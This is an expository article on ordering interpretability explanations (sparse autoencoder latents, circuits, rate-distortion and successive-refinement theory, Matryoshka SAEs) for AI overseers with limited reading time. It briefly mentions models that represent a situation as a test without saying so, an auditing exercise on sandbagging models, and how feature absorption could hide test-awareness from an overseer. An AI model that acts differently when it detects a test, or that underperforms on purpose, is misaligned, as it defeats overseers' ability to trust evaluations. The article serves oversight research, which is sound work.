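# Coarse-to-Fine Explanations of Model Internals for Overseers with Limited Attention

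## What an overseer reads and what a reading budget is

A coarse-to-fine explanation of an AI model's internals gives the most useful information first and then adds detail, so that a reader who stops early has still used the time well. Its readers are overseers, the people or AI systems that examine a model to judge whether it is safe or working as intended. They draw on mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out from the numbers inside a neural network how it reaches its outputs. Some developers already use it to examine models before release. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's audit of its model Claude Opus 4.6, in which readings of the internal state revealed cases where the model represented its situation as a test without mentioning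 it.

A model produces millions of internal numbers for a page of text, and researchers derive more labels and diagrams from those numbers than any overseer has time to read. The amount an overseer can read is the reading budget. The problem is to decide what the overseer should read first, and to determine whether a good short explanation is also a good beginning for a long one.

### Activations, features and latents

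A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it represents every token as a list of numbers called activations. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) uses activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, where each token's list has 2,304 entries. A single entry rarely means anything on its own. The usual hypothesis, superposition, is that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by giving them overlapping directions in the space of activations. A feature is a direction or pattern that stands for one concept.

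The common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write its two halves as

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

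Here $x$ is the activation vector, with $n$ numbers. The encoder, in the first line, multiplies $x$ by a matrix, adds a constant vector and applies $\sigma$, a function that sets every low value to zero. The result, $f(x)$, has $m$ numbers, nearly all of them zero, and $m$ is much larger than $n$. The decoder, in the second line, turns $f(x)$ into $\hat{x}$, an approximation of $x$. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction, and $\hat{x}$ is a constant plus a weighted sum of the few columns whose entries in $f(x)$ are above zero. An entry together with its direction is called a latent. Researchers label a latent by looking at the texts on which it is active. They hope the latent matches a feature the model uses, but it may not.

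Training penalises both the squared error between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ and activity in $f(x)$. The average number of latents active on a token, written L0, measures how sparse $f(x)$ is. One dictionary that Leask and colleagues used has 16,384 latents and an L0 of 43.4. It comes from *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), an open collection for the Gemma 2 models. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), He, Wang and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents on the smallest of three Qwen3 models, aiming for an L0 of 80 or 160.

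An overseer using that Gemma dictionary might have time to read twenty labels. About 43 latents are active on a single token, so more than half would go unread. A 200-token paragraph produces some 8,700 activations, though many are repeats of the same latents. The remainder is everything the budget leaves unread, including anything the SAE failed to reconstruct.

Working auditors also read only a small part of what their tools produce. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) at OpenAI, in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, typically use a dictionary of two million latents. They rank the latents by estimated effect on the bad behaviour and examine the top 100, or one in twenty thousand. An AI auditor can read more but still needs a cut-off. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, compute the top 50 features at each token position across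 50 prompts, then discard the positions where the features share no theme. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), an exercise in catching models that underperform on purpose, includes tables of the ten most frequently active features per model on ordinary instructions. One entry, "Indonesian and Malay language grammatical particles", takes up a tenth of the reading budget for its list.

### Circuits

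A list of active latents shows an overseer which concepts are present but not how they produce the output. To explain how, researchers look for a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that carries out one behaviour. They draw it as a graph with the components as nodes and the connections as edges.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build such graphs for single prompts in *Circuit Tracing*. Their features come from a relative of the SAE that imitates a layer's computation instead of reconstructing its activations. Each edge weight is the source feature's activation times the strength of its connection to the target. About a hundred features are active per token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of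 nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

Much smaller circuits exist in models trained with most of their weights held at zero. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025) trained small models of this kind on Python code, then deleted nodes until they had the smallest circuit that still reached a target loss on a given task. Their circuit for closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges. An early layer marks where the opening quote is and whether it is single or double, and a later attention head copies the type to the end of the string. To check faithfulness, meaning how closely the circuit reproduces what the model does, they froze every node outside the circuit at its average value, and the model still performed well on the task. Deleting the circuit's nodes severely harmed performance. Weight-sparse models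 are very inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to reach frontier capabilities.

### Rate and distortion

Claude Shannon's information theory has exact terms for the trade between length and accuracy. The entropy $H(X)$ of an uncertain quantity $X$ is, roughly, the average number of bits it takes to state its value. $H(X|Y)$ is the number it still takes for someone who already knows $Y$. The difference is the mutual information,

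$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X|Y),$$

or the number of bits that $Y$ supplies about $X$. A label that reads the same on every input supplies none.

Suppose a reader will accept an approximate version $\hat{X}$ of the original, provided the average error, or distortion, stays at or below some level $D$. The rate-distortion function gives the fewest bits per item that can achieve this. The lecture slides *The Rate-Distortion Theorem* define it as

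$$R(D) = \min_{p(\hat{x}|x)\,:\;E\,d(X,\hat{X})\,\le\,D} I(X;\hat{X}).$$

We choose the method whose approximation carries the least information about the original while keeping the expected error within the limit.

Suppose a message reports the flips of a fair coin, and let the distortion be the fraction of flips reported wrongly. Reporting every flip takes one bit per flip. Sending only the first flip of each pair, and letting the reader assume that the second came out the same, takes half a bit per flip and gets a quarter of all flips wrong. The theory gives a minimum of $R(D) = 1 - h(D)$ bits per flip, for $D$ up to one half, where $h(D) = -D\log_2 D - (1-D)\log_2(1-D)$. At $D = 0.25$ this is 0.19 bits, so the scheme uses more than twice as many bits as it needs. The best use of half a bit per flip would reduce the errors to about 11%. Codes get close to these limits only by encoding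 long runs of flips together.

For an overseer, the rate is the amount there is to read, and the distortion is the error that remains after reading it. Measuring distortion requires deciding which errors count. He et al. scored their SAEs in two ways, by the share of variance in the activations that the SAE recovers and by how much the language model's predictions worsen when the SAE's output replaces the real activations. Going from 80 active latents to 160 made little difference to the first score and generally improved the second, so whether doubling the budget is worthwhile depends on which score the overseer trusts.

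The code can also be text instead of latents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train one model to describe an activation in plain English and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The reconstructions recover 60 to 80% of the variance. The descriptions sometimes contain false details, which a reconstruction score does not rule out.

### Explanation as a rate-distortion problem

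Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, apply this way of thinking to explanations in general. They start from the minimum description length principle, which prefers whichever account of some data takes the fewest bits in total. For a model's behaviour the total has two parts:

$$L(\text{behaviour}) = L(\text{explanation}) + L(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{explanation}).$$

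The first term is the explanation's complexity. The second measures its unfaithfulness by how much correction it needs to match the model. Gauderis and colleagues separate the terms, rather than minimising their sum as a statistician with noisy data would, because interpretability researchers have the model itself, with no noise. They minimise complexity subject to a minimum faithfulness that the user sets. They also require that a reader be able to rebuild each component the explanation covers to within a tolerance $\epsilon$, not just match the model's outputs.

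This problem shares vocabulary with Shannon's theory but fits it loosely. $R(D)$ is an average over many draws from a known source, so it suits activations, which number in the millions, better than it suits a single circuit diagram of one model.

Gauderis and colleagues count the bits needed to describe a toy classifier that takes 64 input features and scores two animals and two colours. They count 8 bits for each parameter and 16 for each box or wire in the diagram. The classifier takes 2,096 bits when drawn as one dense block and 1,824 when drawn as two pathways that share a bottleneck. Cutting the wire from the shared part to the colour output also removes eight parameters, which reduces the total by 80 bits, or about 4%, to 1,744. The cut probably helps a person far more than that, since they can now understand the colour half without the animal half.

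A bit count cannot measure that kind of gain, as Gauderis and colleagues partly acknowledge. They split complexity into a part computable from the model's structure and a part that depends on how far the components are from the reader's own concepts, and they optimise only the first. In discussing future work, they admit that standard complexity measures assume unlimited computing capacity and so model humans poorly. They suggest epiplexity, a recent measure designed for an observer with bounded computation, as a possible replacement.

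### Bits, features and edges

Interpretability papers measure the size of an explanation in bits, features or circuit edges. These are different budgets, but they are easy to confuse.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, give the conversion from features to bits. Stating the active latents for one token takes at most about

$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 m)$$

bits, where $B$ is the number of bits for each latent's strength and $\log_2 m$ is the number it takes to say which of the $m$ latents it is. For an SAE on the older model GPT-2 with 65 active latents out of 25,000, and 7 bits of strength, that makes 1,405 bits per token. The raw activations would take 5,376, though the SAE loses some of the detail. By the same formula, twenty latents cost 420 bits from the Gemma dictionary and about 560 from a two-million-latent one like OpenAI's. The overseer reads twenty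 labels in both cases.

An explanation can be shorter by one count and longer by the other. Ayonrinde and colleagues compare a dictionary that has one latent for concept A and one for concept B with another that has three latents, for "A alone", "B alone" and "both". The three-latent dictionary always has the lower L0, because it activates one latent instead of two when A and B occur together. If each concept is present half the time, independently of the other, L0 falls from 1 to 0.75, but coding the latents separately takes about 2.4 bits instead of 2. An overseer should therefore prefer the three-latent dictionary when counting features but not when counting bits.

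The number of edges in a circuit is the number of interactions a reader has to follow. Gao and colleagues use the average number of edges per circuit as their main measure of interpretability. This number depends heavily on the model being studied. At equal loss, circuits in their sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than those in comparable dense models.

An overseer's real limit is time. None of these counts predicts it well, so a budget of "nine edges" or "twenty features" is only a rough proxy for hours of attention. Gao and colleagues spent about a researcher-day on each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand, including the one with nine edges. The LessWrong post *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* cites an estimate that an experienced person needs two hours to analyse one prompt's graph, and such graphs can have tens of thousands of edges even after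 pruning. The jobs differ, however, because Gao and colleagues checked every part by experiment, while the graph reader presumably follows a few main paths.

### One list or many

Each of these methods finds a good explanation at one size or one level of accuracy. Gao and colleagues prune to the smallest circuit that reaches a given loss. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) instead fixes a size and estimates a subgraph of that size that approximates the model's full output. Neither goal requires the smaller explanation to be part of the larger one. If each explanation contains all the smaller ones, they are nested, and an overseer can read them as a single ordered explanation, starting at the top and stopping at any point.

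Views differ on whether one such list can be the best available at every budget. One view is that it can, at least under the conditions that *Successive Refinement of Information* (Equitz and Cover, 1991) derives for data compression, although nobody appears to have applied that theorem directly to model internals. Another is that each budget needs its own explanation, because the best short account may use coarser units than the best long one. A third is that the best order depends on what the overseer wants to know.

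## The case that one ordered explanation can serve every budget

The strongest argument for a single ordered list comes from data compression, where engineers have long wanted messages that a receiver can cut off at any point. Equitz and Cover worked out exactly when such a message can be as accurate at every cutoff as one designed for that length, and several common kinds of data meet their condition. Results about explanations of simple classifiers also support a single order.

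### When stopping early costs nothing

A sender can describe a long sequence of numbers in two stages. The first message uses $R_1$ bits per number and leaves an average error of $D_1$. The second brings the total to $R_2$ bits per number and reduces the error to $D_2$. The rate-distortion function $R(D)$ gives the minimum bits per number needed for an average error of $D$, so $R_1$ cannot be less than $R(D_1)$ and $R_2$ cannot be less than $R(D_2)$. The source is successively refinable if, for any two error levels, the same pair of messages can reach both minimums. A receiver then has the best possible description for the number of bits read, whether they stop after the first message or read both.

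Write $X$ for the source, $\hat{X}_1$ for the coarse reconstruction and $\hat{X}_2$ for the fine one. Equitz and Cover prove that refinement from $D_1$ to $D_2$ without loss is possible if and only if there are reconstructions that keep within the two error limits, use the minimum information, $I(X;\hat{X}_1) = R(D_1)$ and $I(X;\hat{X}_2) = R(D_2)$, and form a Markov chain:

$$X \to \hat{X}_2 \to \hat{X}_1$$

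The chain means that $\hat{X}_1$ depends on the source only through $\hat{X}_2$, so anyone with the fine version could produce the coarse one without the source. For example, someone with only a photograph can shrink it to make a thumbnail, but can't make a thumbnail that shows something just outside the photograph's frame.

Both halves of the proof rest on splitting the information that the two reconstructions carry together:

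$$I(X;\hat{X}_1,\hat{X}_2) = I(X;\hat{X}_2) + I(X;\hat{X}_1\,|\,\hat{X}_2)$$

The last term is the information about the source that the coarse version contains and the fine version does not. If the Markov condition holds, this term is zero and the total is $R(D_2)$. The condition is therefore sufficient, because El Gamal and Cover's earlier theorem on sending several descriptions of one source guarantees a code that delivers both reconstructions at that total rate, with $R(D_1)$ of it in the coarse message.

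To prove necessity, suppose some code achieves the minimum rate at both stages. A result of Ahlswede's implies that its total rate, $R(D_2)$, is at least $I(X;\hat{X}_1,\hat{X}_2)$ for some pair of reconstructions within the error limits. By the chain rule, this information equals $I(X;\hat{X}_2) + I(X;\hat{X}_1\mid\hat{X}_2)$. The first term is at least $R(D_2)$ by the definition of the rate-distortion function, so the second must be zero, which is the Markov condition. Koshelev had published the sufficiency half about a decade earlier, and *On Finite Blocklength Lossy Source Coding* (2023) credits both results.

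### The Gaussian case

For a Gaussian source with variance $\sigma^2$ and squared error, the rate-distortion function is

$$R(D) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(\sigma^2/D),$$

so each extra bit per number divides the error by four. With variance 1, one bit leaves an error of 1/4 and a second bit leaves 1/16. A sender who plans for two bits from the start can do no better than 1/16, so nothing is wasted by sending the best one-bit description first.

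This works because a Gaussian number can be split into independent Gaussian pieces. In this example the coarse reconstruction has variance 3/4, the correction has variance 3/16 and the remaining error has variance 1/16, which add up to 1. The fine reconstruction is the coarse one plus the correction, and the source is the fine reconstruction plus the error, so the three form the required Markov chain.

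Equitz and Cover's code has the shape of a tree. To describe a block of $n$ numbers using one bit per number at each stage, the sender and receiver agree in advance on $2^n$ random coarse sequences, which are the branches near the root. They also agree on $2^n$ random corrections, which lead from any branch to its leaves. The sender transmits the index of the coarse sequence closest to the data, then the index of the correction that brings the sum closest. With $n = 10$, finding both takes 2,048 comparisons, while searching all the two-bit descriptions at once would take more than a million.

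Equitz and Cover prove that two other families are refinable. The first is any source with finitely many symbols, with error measured as the fraction of symbols reported wrongly. The second is the Laplacian distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the Gaussian, with error measured as the absolute difference. The coin flips of the previous section belong to the first family. A sender can use 0.19 bits per flip to report all but 25% of the flips correctly, then add 0.31 bits per flip to reduce the error to 11%, the lowest possible with 0.5 bits per flip.

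Not every source is successively refinable. *Strong Successive Refinability and Rate-Distortion-Complexity Tradeoff* (2015) gives symmetric mixtures of Gaussians under squared error as an exception. This matters here because activations built from concepts that are either present or absent probably look more like a mixture than like one Gaussian.

Any source with finite variance and stable long-run averages has an ordered code that does as well as one for a Gaussian source of the same variance. *Rateless Lossy Compression via the Extremes* (No and Weissman, 2014) builds this code from a very short message that gives only the position of the largest of $n$ Gaussian values. The receiver can guess that value's size, because the largest of $n$ standard Gaussian values is nearly always close to $\sqrt{2\ln n}$. Hardly any code that short reduces the error more. The sender then subtracts the receiver's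 guess, mixes all the entries with a rotation agreed in advance, and sends the position of the new largest entry. Repeating this gives the receiver a running sum whose error stays close to the Gaussian limit at every stage, provided $n$ is large. Non-Gaussian data also need a rotation before the first step.

The Gaussian is the hardest source of a given variance to compress under squared error, so this result is a worst-case guarantee. Data with more structure may allow much better descriptions, and those need not nest. The first step resembles an auditor's habit of reading the most active latents first. But after a rotation, each entry is a random mixture of all the original entries, so a list of the largest would mean nothing to a human reader.

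### Explanations that add up

An SAE rebuilds an activation as a sum of directions, so an overseer who reads its latents one at a time receives the terms of that sum. Refinement codes in general are less restricted, because the receiver may interpret the same follow-up message differently depending on the coarse message before it, as if a label's meaning depended on the labels above it in the list.

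*Additive Successive Refinement* (Tuncel and Rose, 2003) studies codes without that freedom. In an additive code, the receiver refines its reconstruction by adding a term that depends only on the new message. With 1,000 coarse messages and 1,000 follow-ups, the receiver needs memory for 2,000 vectors instead of the roughly one million that an unrestricted receiver stores.

For a refinable source, an additive code loses nothing if and only if some optimal correction is statistically independent of the coarse reconstruction. Gaussian sources under squared error and Laplacian sources under absolute error meet this condition. Other continuous sources also meet it once the error is small enough for the Shannon lower bound to be exact.

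Tuncel and Rose also give a source that is refinable but never additively. The source is either 0 or 1, and the receiver may guess any number in between, with the guess judged by squared error. Suppose the coarse guess is 0.3 or 0.7 and the fine guess is 0.1 or 0.9. The correction is −0.2 or +0.6 from 0.3, and −0.6 or +0.2 from 0.7. The correction depends on the first guess, so no single list of corrections works for both. A second example, with three symbols, allows lossless additive refinement at some error levels but not at others.

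This is awkward for SAEs, because a concept that is either present or absent is more like a 0-or-1 variable than a Gaussian. But the examples cover one source described in two stages, and nobody seems to have worked out how much an additive code loses with thousands of latents.

Principal component analysis is a case where additive descriptions nest perfectly. It looks for the $k$ directions that lose the least squared error when the data are projected onto them. As Szwagier and Pennec (2025), in *Nested subspace learning with flags*, explain, the best $k$-dimensional subspace is

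$$S_k^* = \text{Span}(v_1, \ldots, v_k),$$

where $v_1, v_2, \ldots$ are the eigenvectors of the data's covariance matrix, in decreasing order of the variance along them. The best three directions therefore contain the best two, apart from ties. If the variances are 6, 3 and 1, keeping one direction leaves an error of 4 and keeping two leaves 1. The directions are at right angles, so each removes its own share of the error regardless of the others. Choosing one direction at a time gives the same answer as choosing all $k$ together.

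This depends on the objective. Szwagier and Pennec point out that the best subspaces for different dimensions generally do not nest, for example when one minimises average distance instead of average squared distance to make the result less sensitive to outliers. Principal directions also need not correspond to concepts a person would recognise.

Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, come closer to the overseer's problem. They treat an SAE as a code between a sender and a receiver who already share the dictionary. The sender transmits only the active latents. The rate $R$ is the average number of active latents, and the distortion $D$ is the average squared error. In their simplified model, concepts are either present or absent and their directions are at right angles and of equal length. If every latent matches exactly one concept,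 then

$$D + R = \text{average number of concepts present}.$$

Each latent read removes exactly one unit of error. If a token has five active concepts, the error falls from 5 to 4 to 3 and so on, whichever latent is read first. If the list must use latents of this kind, each of the 120 possible orderings is therefore the best available at every length.

The order does matter for the dictionary as a whole. Leaving a concept out adds its frequency to the average error, so the best dictionary of any given size contains the most frequent concepts. Each larger dictionary therefore contains the smaller ones, and the rarest concepts are added last. This is an inference from Mencattini and colleagues' formula, not a result they state. The order would be worrying for an overseer looking for rare misbehaviour. The formula also fails if latents can mix concepts. Mencattini and colleagues prove that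 an SAE with mixed latents can sometimes reach a lower error at the same rate.

### Logarithmic loss and the problem of ties

Squared error measures how well a receiver guesses a number. An overseer often wants to know how likely something is, and the standard measure for that is logarithmic loss. The reader assigns a probability $q(x)$ to every possibility, and the loss is $\log_2(1/q(x))$ for the possibility $x$ that turns out to be true. A reader who gave the truth a probability of 1/8 loses 3 bits.

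No and Weissman (2017), in *Universality of Logarithmic Loss in Lossy Compression*, start from the rate-distortion function for this measure, which is a straight line:

$$R(D) = H(X) - D$$

Every bit of information lowers the loss by exactly one bit, so every discrete memoryless source (one that draws each symbol independently from a finite set) is successively refinable. The sender can describe the start of the sequence perfectly and leave the rest for later.

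This is the most general result in favour of a single ordered list, but it also shows how little optimality can settle. Take any facts $Z_1, Z_2, \ldots$ about $X$, in any order, and suppose that the sender spends on each one only the bits needed by someone who has read the earlier ones. After $k$ facts the reader has received $H(Z_1,\ldots,Z_k)$ bits. The remaining loss is

$$H(X\,|\,Z_1,\ldots,Z_k) = H(X) - H(Z_1,\ldots,Z_k),$$

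which lies exactly on the line. The order made no difference. All that matters is that no bits repeat what the reader could already work out.

Suppose an overseer wants to know three things about a model's internal state on some prompt: whether it represents the text as French, whether it represents a date, and whether it represents the situation as a test. If the three are independent and each is equally likely to be true or false, the overseer starts with 3 bits of uncertainty, and any one answer reduces that to 2. Almost any safety auditor would want the third answer first, but logarithmic loss over the whole state treats all three as equally useful.

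No and Weissman extend the result to a final stage with any other distortion measure, such as squared error, as long as the earlier stages use logarithmic loss. Their proof blurs the best fine reconstruction until the right amount of uncertainty about the source remains. Many different blurs work, so the theorem again guarantees that a good coarse description exists but doesn't identify a useful one.

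Gong and Gong (2026) ran into the same problem with text in *Making Language the Low-Rate Code of Vision*, where they built an image code whose early parts correspond to captions of increasing length. They prove that the caption stages waste nothing exactly when each shorter caption can be worked out from the next longer one, as it can if it is a summary made from that caption alone. Writing the captions independently broke this rule and lowered the score by 5 points on GenEval, which tests whether generated images match their prompts. Truncating one long caption at different lengths satisfies the rule but still lowered the score by 3 points, because the first few words of a long caption do not summarize the rest. A developer who explains a model to overseers by truncating a long report could make the same mistake.

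### Rankings of input features

Research on classifiers has a counterpart to these results that does not depend on codes. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) studies sufficient reasons, which are sets of input features whose values determine the classifier's output, whatever values the other features take. The smallest such set is a natural short explanation of a decision.

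For a perceptron, a network with no hidden layers, the smallest set is easy to find. A perceptron takes inputs $x_i$ that are 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when

$$w_1x_1 + \cdots + w_nx_n + b \ge 0.$$

Suppose the output is 1. The importance of feature $i$ is $w_i$ if the feature is on and $-w_i$ if it is off. The algorithm reveals features in decreasing order of importance until the sum is certain to be high enough for an output of 1, whatever the values of the remaining features. Barceló and colleagues prove that no smaller set of features guarantees this output.

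Suppose a perceptron has four features with weights 5, 3, 2 and 1, all of them on, and outputs 1 when the weights of the features that are on sum to at least 6. The first feature guarantees a sum of only 5, but the first two guarantee 8, so they are a smallest sufficient set. If the threshold rises to 9, the first three are needed, which guarantee 10. Ranking the features by weight does not depend on the threshold, so the set for a stricter threshold always extends the set for a looser one.

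The proof swaps features one at a time. Replacing a revealed feature with a more important unrevealed one never lowers the guaranteed sum. Barceló and colleagues use this to find the smallest sufficient set. It also means that, for every $k$, the top $k$ features give the strongest guarantee of any $k$ features, so one ranking serves every budget here.

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, extend the approach to a richer class of models. A neural additive model runs each input feature through its own small network and adds up the results:

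$$f(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i)$$

A feature's importance is how far its term could move the total towards the opposite decision if the feature changed within an allowed range. Neural network verification software bounds each importance and tightens the bounds until the ranking is clear. If a prefix of the ranking is sufficient, every longer prefix is too, so with $n$ features a binary search finds the smallest sufficient prefix in about $\log_2 n$ further checks. For a general network, finding the smallest sufficient set can take a number of checks that grows exponentially with $n$.

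Bassan and colleagues compared this with an older method that starts with all the features and goes through them one by one, dropping each one it can. That method stops at a set from which no single feature can be removed, but a different set might be much smaller. They ran the older method once with the features in their listed order and once with them sorted by a measure of sensitivity. The table shows the average size of each explanation, in features, and the average time taken to compute it.

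| Dataset | Ranked search | Listed order | Sensitivity order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.0 features, 36 s | 16.6 features, 635 s | 16.3 features, 637 s |
| Credit | 3.8 features, 133 s | 12.4 features, 474 s | 3.8 features, 408 s |
| Home-equity loans | 5.6 features, 318 s | 15.6 features, 146 s | 9.5 features, 250 s |

The ranked search gave much shorter explanations in most cases, although it was slower on the home-equity data. Proof was necessary, because when Bassan and colleagues replaced it with 1,000 evenly spaced samples per check, the explanations were even shorter, but only 31% of them on the credit data and 25% on the home-equity data were sufficient.

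These results depend on each feature contributing separately. In a network with hidden layers, a feature can matter only when combined with another, so neither has a fixed importance. Barceló and colleagues show that deciding whether such a network has a sufficient reason of a given size is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete. Such problems are believed to be hard even for a computer that could solve any NP problem in one step.

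This makes a fast, general ranking very unlikely. If an algorithm could quickly rank any network's features so that the smallest sufficient set always came first, a solver for NP problems could find that set by testing a few prefixes of the ranking, and the problem would be easier than complexity theorists believe. But the hardness result covers only the worst case, so a particular network may still have a good ranking, and an approximate one may be enough for an overseer. Neither the positive results nor the hardness result applies directly to language models, because these models have many hidden layers and overseers read their internal features instead of their inputs.

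### What the theorems assume

Applying the refinement theorems to explanations of a model's internals requires at least three assumptions, and overseers do not fully meet any of them.

The theorems apply in the limit of long blocks. One bit per number leaves an error of 1/4 only if the sender encodes many Gaussian numbers together. With one bit for a single number, the sender does best to report whether it is positive, which leaves an error of 0.3634. Refinement can also fail at this scale, since Equitz and Cover show that the best three-bit description of one Gaussian number does not extend the best two-bit one. *Finite-Blocklength Information Theory* (2025) surveys the theory of how to correct for limited block length.

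An overseer who studies one circuit or one suspicious answer has a block of length one. Millions of activations would make a long block, but a code that approached the limit would have to describe them jointly, and no part of its message would explain a particular token. An SAE describes each token separately, which is less efficient but lets a person read the result. The usual assumption that the numbers are independent is less of a problem because, as Tuncel and Rose note, Effros extended the refinement results to sources whose successive values depend on each other, as the tokens of a text do.

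The theorems also assume an ideal decoder that knows the whole codebook, remembers every earlier message and draws every valid inference from them. For a block of 100 numbers at one bit each, the Gaussian codebook has to list $2^{100}$ coarse sequences. Mencattini and colleagues likewise assume that both sides already have the SAE's dictionary, and they don't count it towards the rate. A human overseer has not memorised the dictionary and has to rely on labels, which may be vague or wrong. An AI overseer could hold more of the dictionary in memory, but it might still not draw the right inferences.

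Finally, the sender must know in advance how the receiver will measure error. The measure can differ between the stages, as in the version of the theorem in *On Finite Blocklength Lossy Source Coding*, but both measures must be fixed before the code is built. In Gong and Gong's example of what can go wrong otherwise, a source consists of two independent Gaussian numbers, $A$ with a large variance and $B$ with a small one, and the code is optimal for squared error at every length. If the variances are 16 and 1, the first two bits go entirely to $A$. A reader who wants to know only whether $B$ is positive learns nothing from them, although one bit would have been enough.

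## Feature dictionaries trained to be read in order

An ordinary SAE gives its latents no meaningful order. Shuffling the dictionary, together with the matching parts of the encoder, leaves every reconstruction the same, so a latent's position doesn't indicate its importance. To produce a list that readers can cut off at any point, researchers can sort the latents after training or train the early latents to work without the later ones. The second method predates the use of SAEs to interpret language models.

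### Nested dropout

Rippel, Gelbart and Adams (2014), in *Learning Ordered Representations with Nested Dropout*, worked with autoencoders, which turn an input into a code and rebuild the input from it. At each training step, nested dropout picks a random cutoff $\ell$ and deletes every entry of the code after it. Averaged over the cutoffs, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell} p(\ell)\,\|x - \hat{x}_\ell\|^2,$$

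where $\hat{x}_\ell$ is the reconstruction from the first $\ell$ entries and $p(\ell)$ is the probability of that cutoff. The first entry survives every cutoff and the last survives only the longest, so the loss is lowest when the most useful information comes first.

If the decoder is linear and its directions are at right angles, this loss has a single best solution, the principal components in decreasing order of variance. An ordinary linear autoencoder finds only the space those components span. Imposing the order does not make reconstruction worse in this case, because every best solution under nested dropout is also a best solution without it.

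Late entries learn slowly, however. *σ-PCA* (2023) gives the geometric distribution as a typical choice for $p(\ell)$. If each entry survives 90% as often as the one before, the fiftieth takes part in only about one training step in 175. Rippel and colleagues suggested freezing the early entries once they have settled. Another remedy is to sum the losses for all cutoffs at every step, but *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* (2020) reports that this does not find the best solution efficiently when the code is long.

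Matryoshka representation learning, which Kusupati and colleagues introduced in 2022 and named after Russian nesting dolls, uses only a few cutoffs. A network produces one long vector, and the loss adds up the network's errors on its task when it uses only the first $m_1$ numbers, only the first $m_2$, and so on. A user with little computing power can then keep just the beginning of each vector.

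### Splitting and absorption

SAE researchers adopted this idea mainly to fix feature splitting, a problem in large dictionaries. A small dictionary may have one latent for punctuation marks, while a larger one has separate latents for commas, periods and question marks and none for punctuation in general.

In feature absorption, the general latent remains but fails to activate on some of the inputs it should cover. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a four-layer model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, one latent was active on "she", "her", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent did not activate on "Lily", because a new latent responded to that name alone.

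Absorption happens because it reduces the number of active latents. Without it, reconstructing the activation for "Lily" takes one latent for female words and another for the name. If the direction of the "Lily" latent includes the female direction, that latent can reconstruct the same activation alone. The error is the same with one fewer active latent, so training favours a dictionary in which the latent for female words doesn't fire on "Lily".

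An overseer therefore can't treat an inactive broad latent as evidence that the concept is absent. Suppose a dictionary has a latent labelled "this is a test", and a narrower latent for one famous benchmark has absorbed that case. On a question from that benchmark, the broad latent stays inactive even if the model represents the question as a test, and an overseer who reads only the broad labels will miss this. The overseer can't learn of the exception from the broad latent's label either, because the label reflects only the texts on which the latent is active.

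### The Matryoshka SAE

Bussmann and colleagues' remedy is to make the early part of the dictionary rebuild the activations by itself. In their main experiment the dictionary has 65,536 latents, and training goes through three steps:

1. The encoder computes the activations of all the latents.
2. A rule called BatchTopK keeps only the largest ones across a batch of tokens. With a target of 40 and a batch of 2,048 tokens, it keeps the largest 81,920, so some tokens get more than 40 active latents and others fewer.
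3. The decoder makes five reconstructions, using the first 2,048 latents, the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and all 65,536.

The loss adds up the errors of the five:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of five sizes, $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, and the last term discourages latents that are never active.

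Suppose the latent for female words is among the first 2,048 and the "Lily" latent is number 40,000. If the female-words latent didn't fire on "Lily", the full reconstruction would still need one fewer active latent. But the other four reconstructions can't use latent 40,000, so they would miss the female direction on that token, and the loss would count that error four times.

Bussmann and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs on 500 million tokens, using activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. To measure absorption, they trained simple classifiers on the raw activations to recognise a word's first letter, then checked how often the latents for that letter failed to fire on a word because a narrower latent fired instead. At an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. The Matryoshka SAE needed an average of one latent per letter instead of three.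 However, it explained 70% of the variance rather than 72% and took about 50% longer to train. This seems a good trade for an overseer, although the test covers only spelling, and the gain could be smaller for a concept such as deception.

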